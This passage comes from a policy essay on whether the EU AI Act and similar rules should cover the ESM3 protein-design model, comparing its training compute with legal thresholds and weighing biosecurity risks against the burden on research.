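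6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

This is less than a hundredth of the published figure. The same calculation for the 98-billion-parameter version gives about 4.5 × 10^23, which is much closer, so the published figure probably belongs to that version. The table compares both with the legal thresholds, including the 10^23 operations that the Commission's guidelines use as one sign that a model is general-purpose.

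| Threshold | Operations | Largest ESM3 (1.07 × 10^24) | Downloadable ESM3 (about 6.5 × 10^21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, sign of a general-purpose model | 10^23 | 1,070% of the threshold | 6.5% |
| EU, presumption of high-impact capabilities | 10^25 | 10.7% | 0.065% |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | 1.07% | 0.0065% |

The correction weakens one part of the paper's argument. The downloadable version probably falls well short of the 10^23 mark, though Qureshi and colleagues believe it passes. They focus on this version because it is the easiest for an attacker to obtain.

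Besides using enough computation in training, a general-purpose model should, under the Commission's guidelines, be able to generate language, or to make images or video from text. The Commission argues that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that nothing else gives them such a wide range of abilities. ESM3 produces proteins instead. The guidelines exclude models that only play chess or simulate physical systems, even if their training took 10^24 operations. So a model can be very good at designing proteins and still not be assessed for systemic risk, because it isn't general-purpose.

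Qureshi and colleagues accept that the rules don't currently cover ESM3, but argue that they should. The introduction to the AI Act lists helping people develop weapons, including biological ones, among the systemic risks. An annex includes biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider when designating models. The introduction also suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters, and the model can also do several different jobs within biology.

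They also divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small improvements can add up, because an attacker has to succeed at every step. Nobody has measured the real chances of success, but if AI raised a hypothetical 50% chance at each of four steps to 60%, the chance of completing all four would roughly double, from about 6% to 13%.

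That lack of measurement is a large part of the case against. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on ESM3's documentation and call them subjective. They also combine practical barriers, such as getting materials and laboratory access, into one of their seven steps. Peppin and colleagues doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real danger. EvolutionaryScale trained the downloadable model without sequences unique to viruses or sequences from a list of dangerous agents, though someone with the right data might be able to restore some of the missing ability.

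Calling ESM3 general-purpose is also an exaggeration. All its tasks concern proteins, so it is specialized in the same way as a program that plays chess, annotates games and composes chess puzzles. The Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, and ESM3 can't do most of what those models can. Stricter rules would also burden researchers who use such tools to design vaccines and treatments.

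Qureshi and colleagues are right about the gap, but ESM3 is a weak example of a dangerous model that falls into it. If a future protein model made a pandemic much easier to cause, it would make no sense to exempt it because it lacked general abilities. They would prefer the Commission to designate ESM3 under the existing rules and revise its guidelines, which already allow exceptions for models that fail the usual test but still show significant generality. It would be better to amend the Act, as they also propose, so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. The Commission would then not have to classify a protein model as general-purpose in order to regulate it.

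They expect such an amendment to take a long time. But the EU can move faster. Parliament approved the nudification ban in June 2026, less than six months after the Grok scandal. The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

### Using both kinds of rule

The speed of that vote also illustrates that rules about use tend to arrive after the harm, which is their main weakness. The regulation cites the widespread use of these systems as a reason for the ban. A late ban can still protect the next victim of a fake nude, but it would be of little use after an engineered pandemic. A fine would also hardly deter someone willing to cause one.

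Rules that target capability can apply before anyone is hurt, but they can burden developers whose models turn out to be harmless. They also do little about harm from a mediocre image generator on a popular social network.

The two kinds of rule can be combined because they apply at different points. A company that trains a very large model can be required to test it for dangerous abilities, and a company that offers an image tool can be required to stop people from using it to make fake nude images of strangers. A company that does both can comply with both rules. Regulators can adopt both without deciding whether superintelligence is the real danger.

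Thresholds can also differ between fields. In 2023 an executive order by President Biden required American developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest version of ESM3 was above the lower threshold, while the downloadable version was probably below it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

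Even a low computing threshold would therefore miss some small tools, and lowering it further would cover a lot of harmless research. For specialist models, computation is more useful for deciding which models to test than for measuring danger. Regulators could consider it alongside other warning signs, such as training on data about dangerous viruses, and then base any limits on access on the test results. Companies that make DNA to order could also screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would provide some protection regardless of which model designed them.
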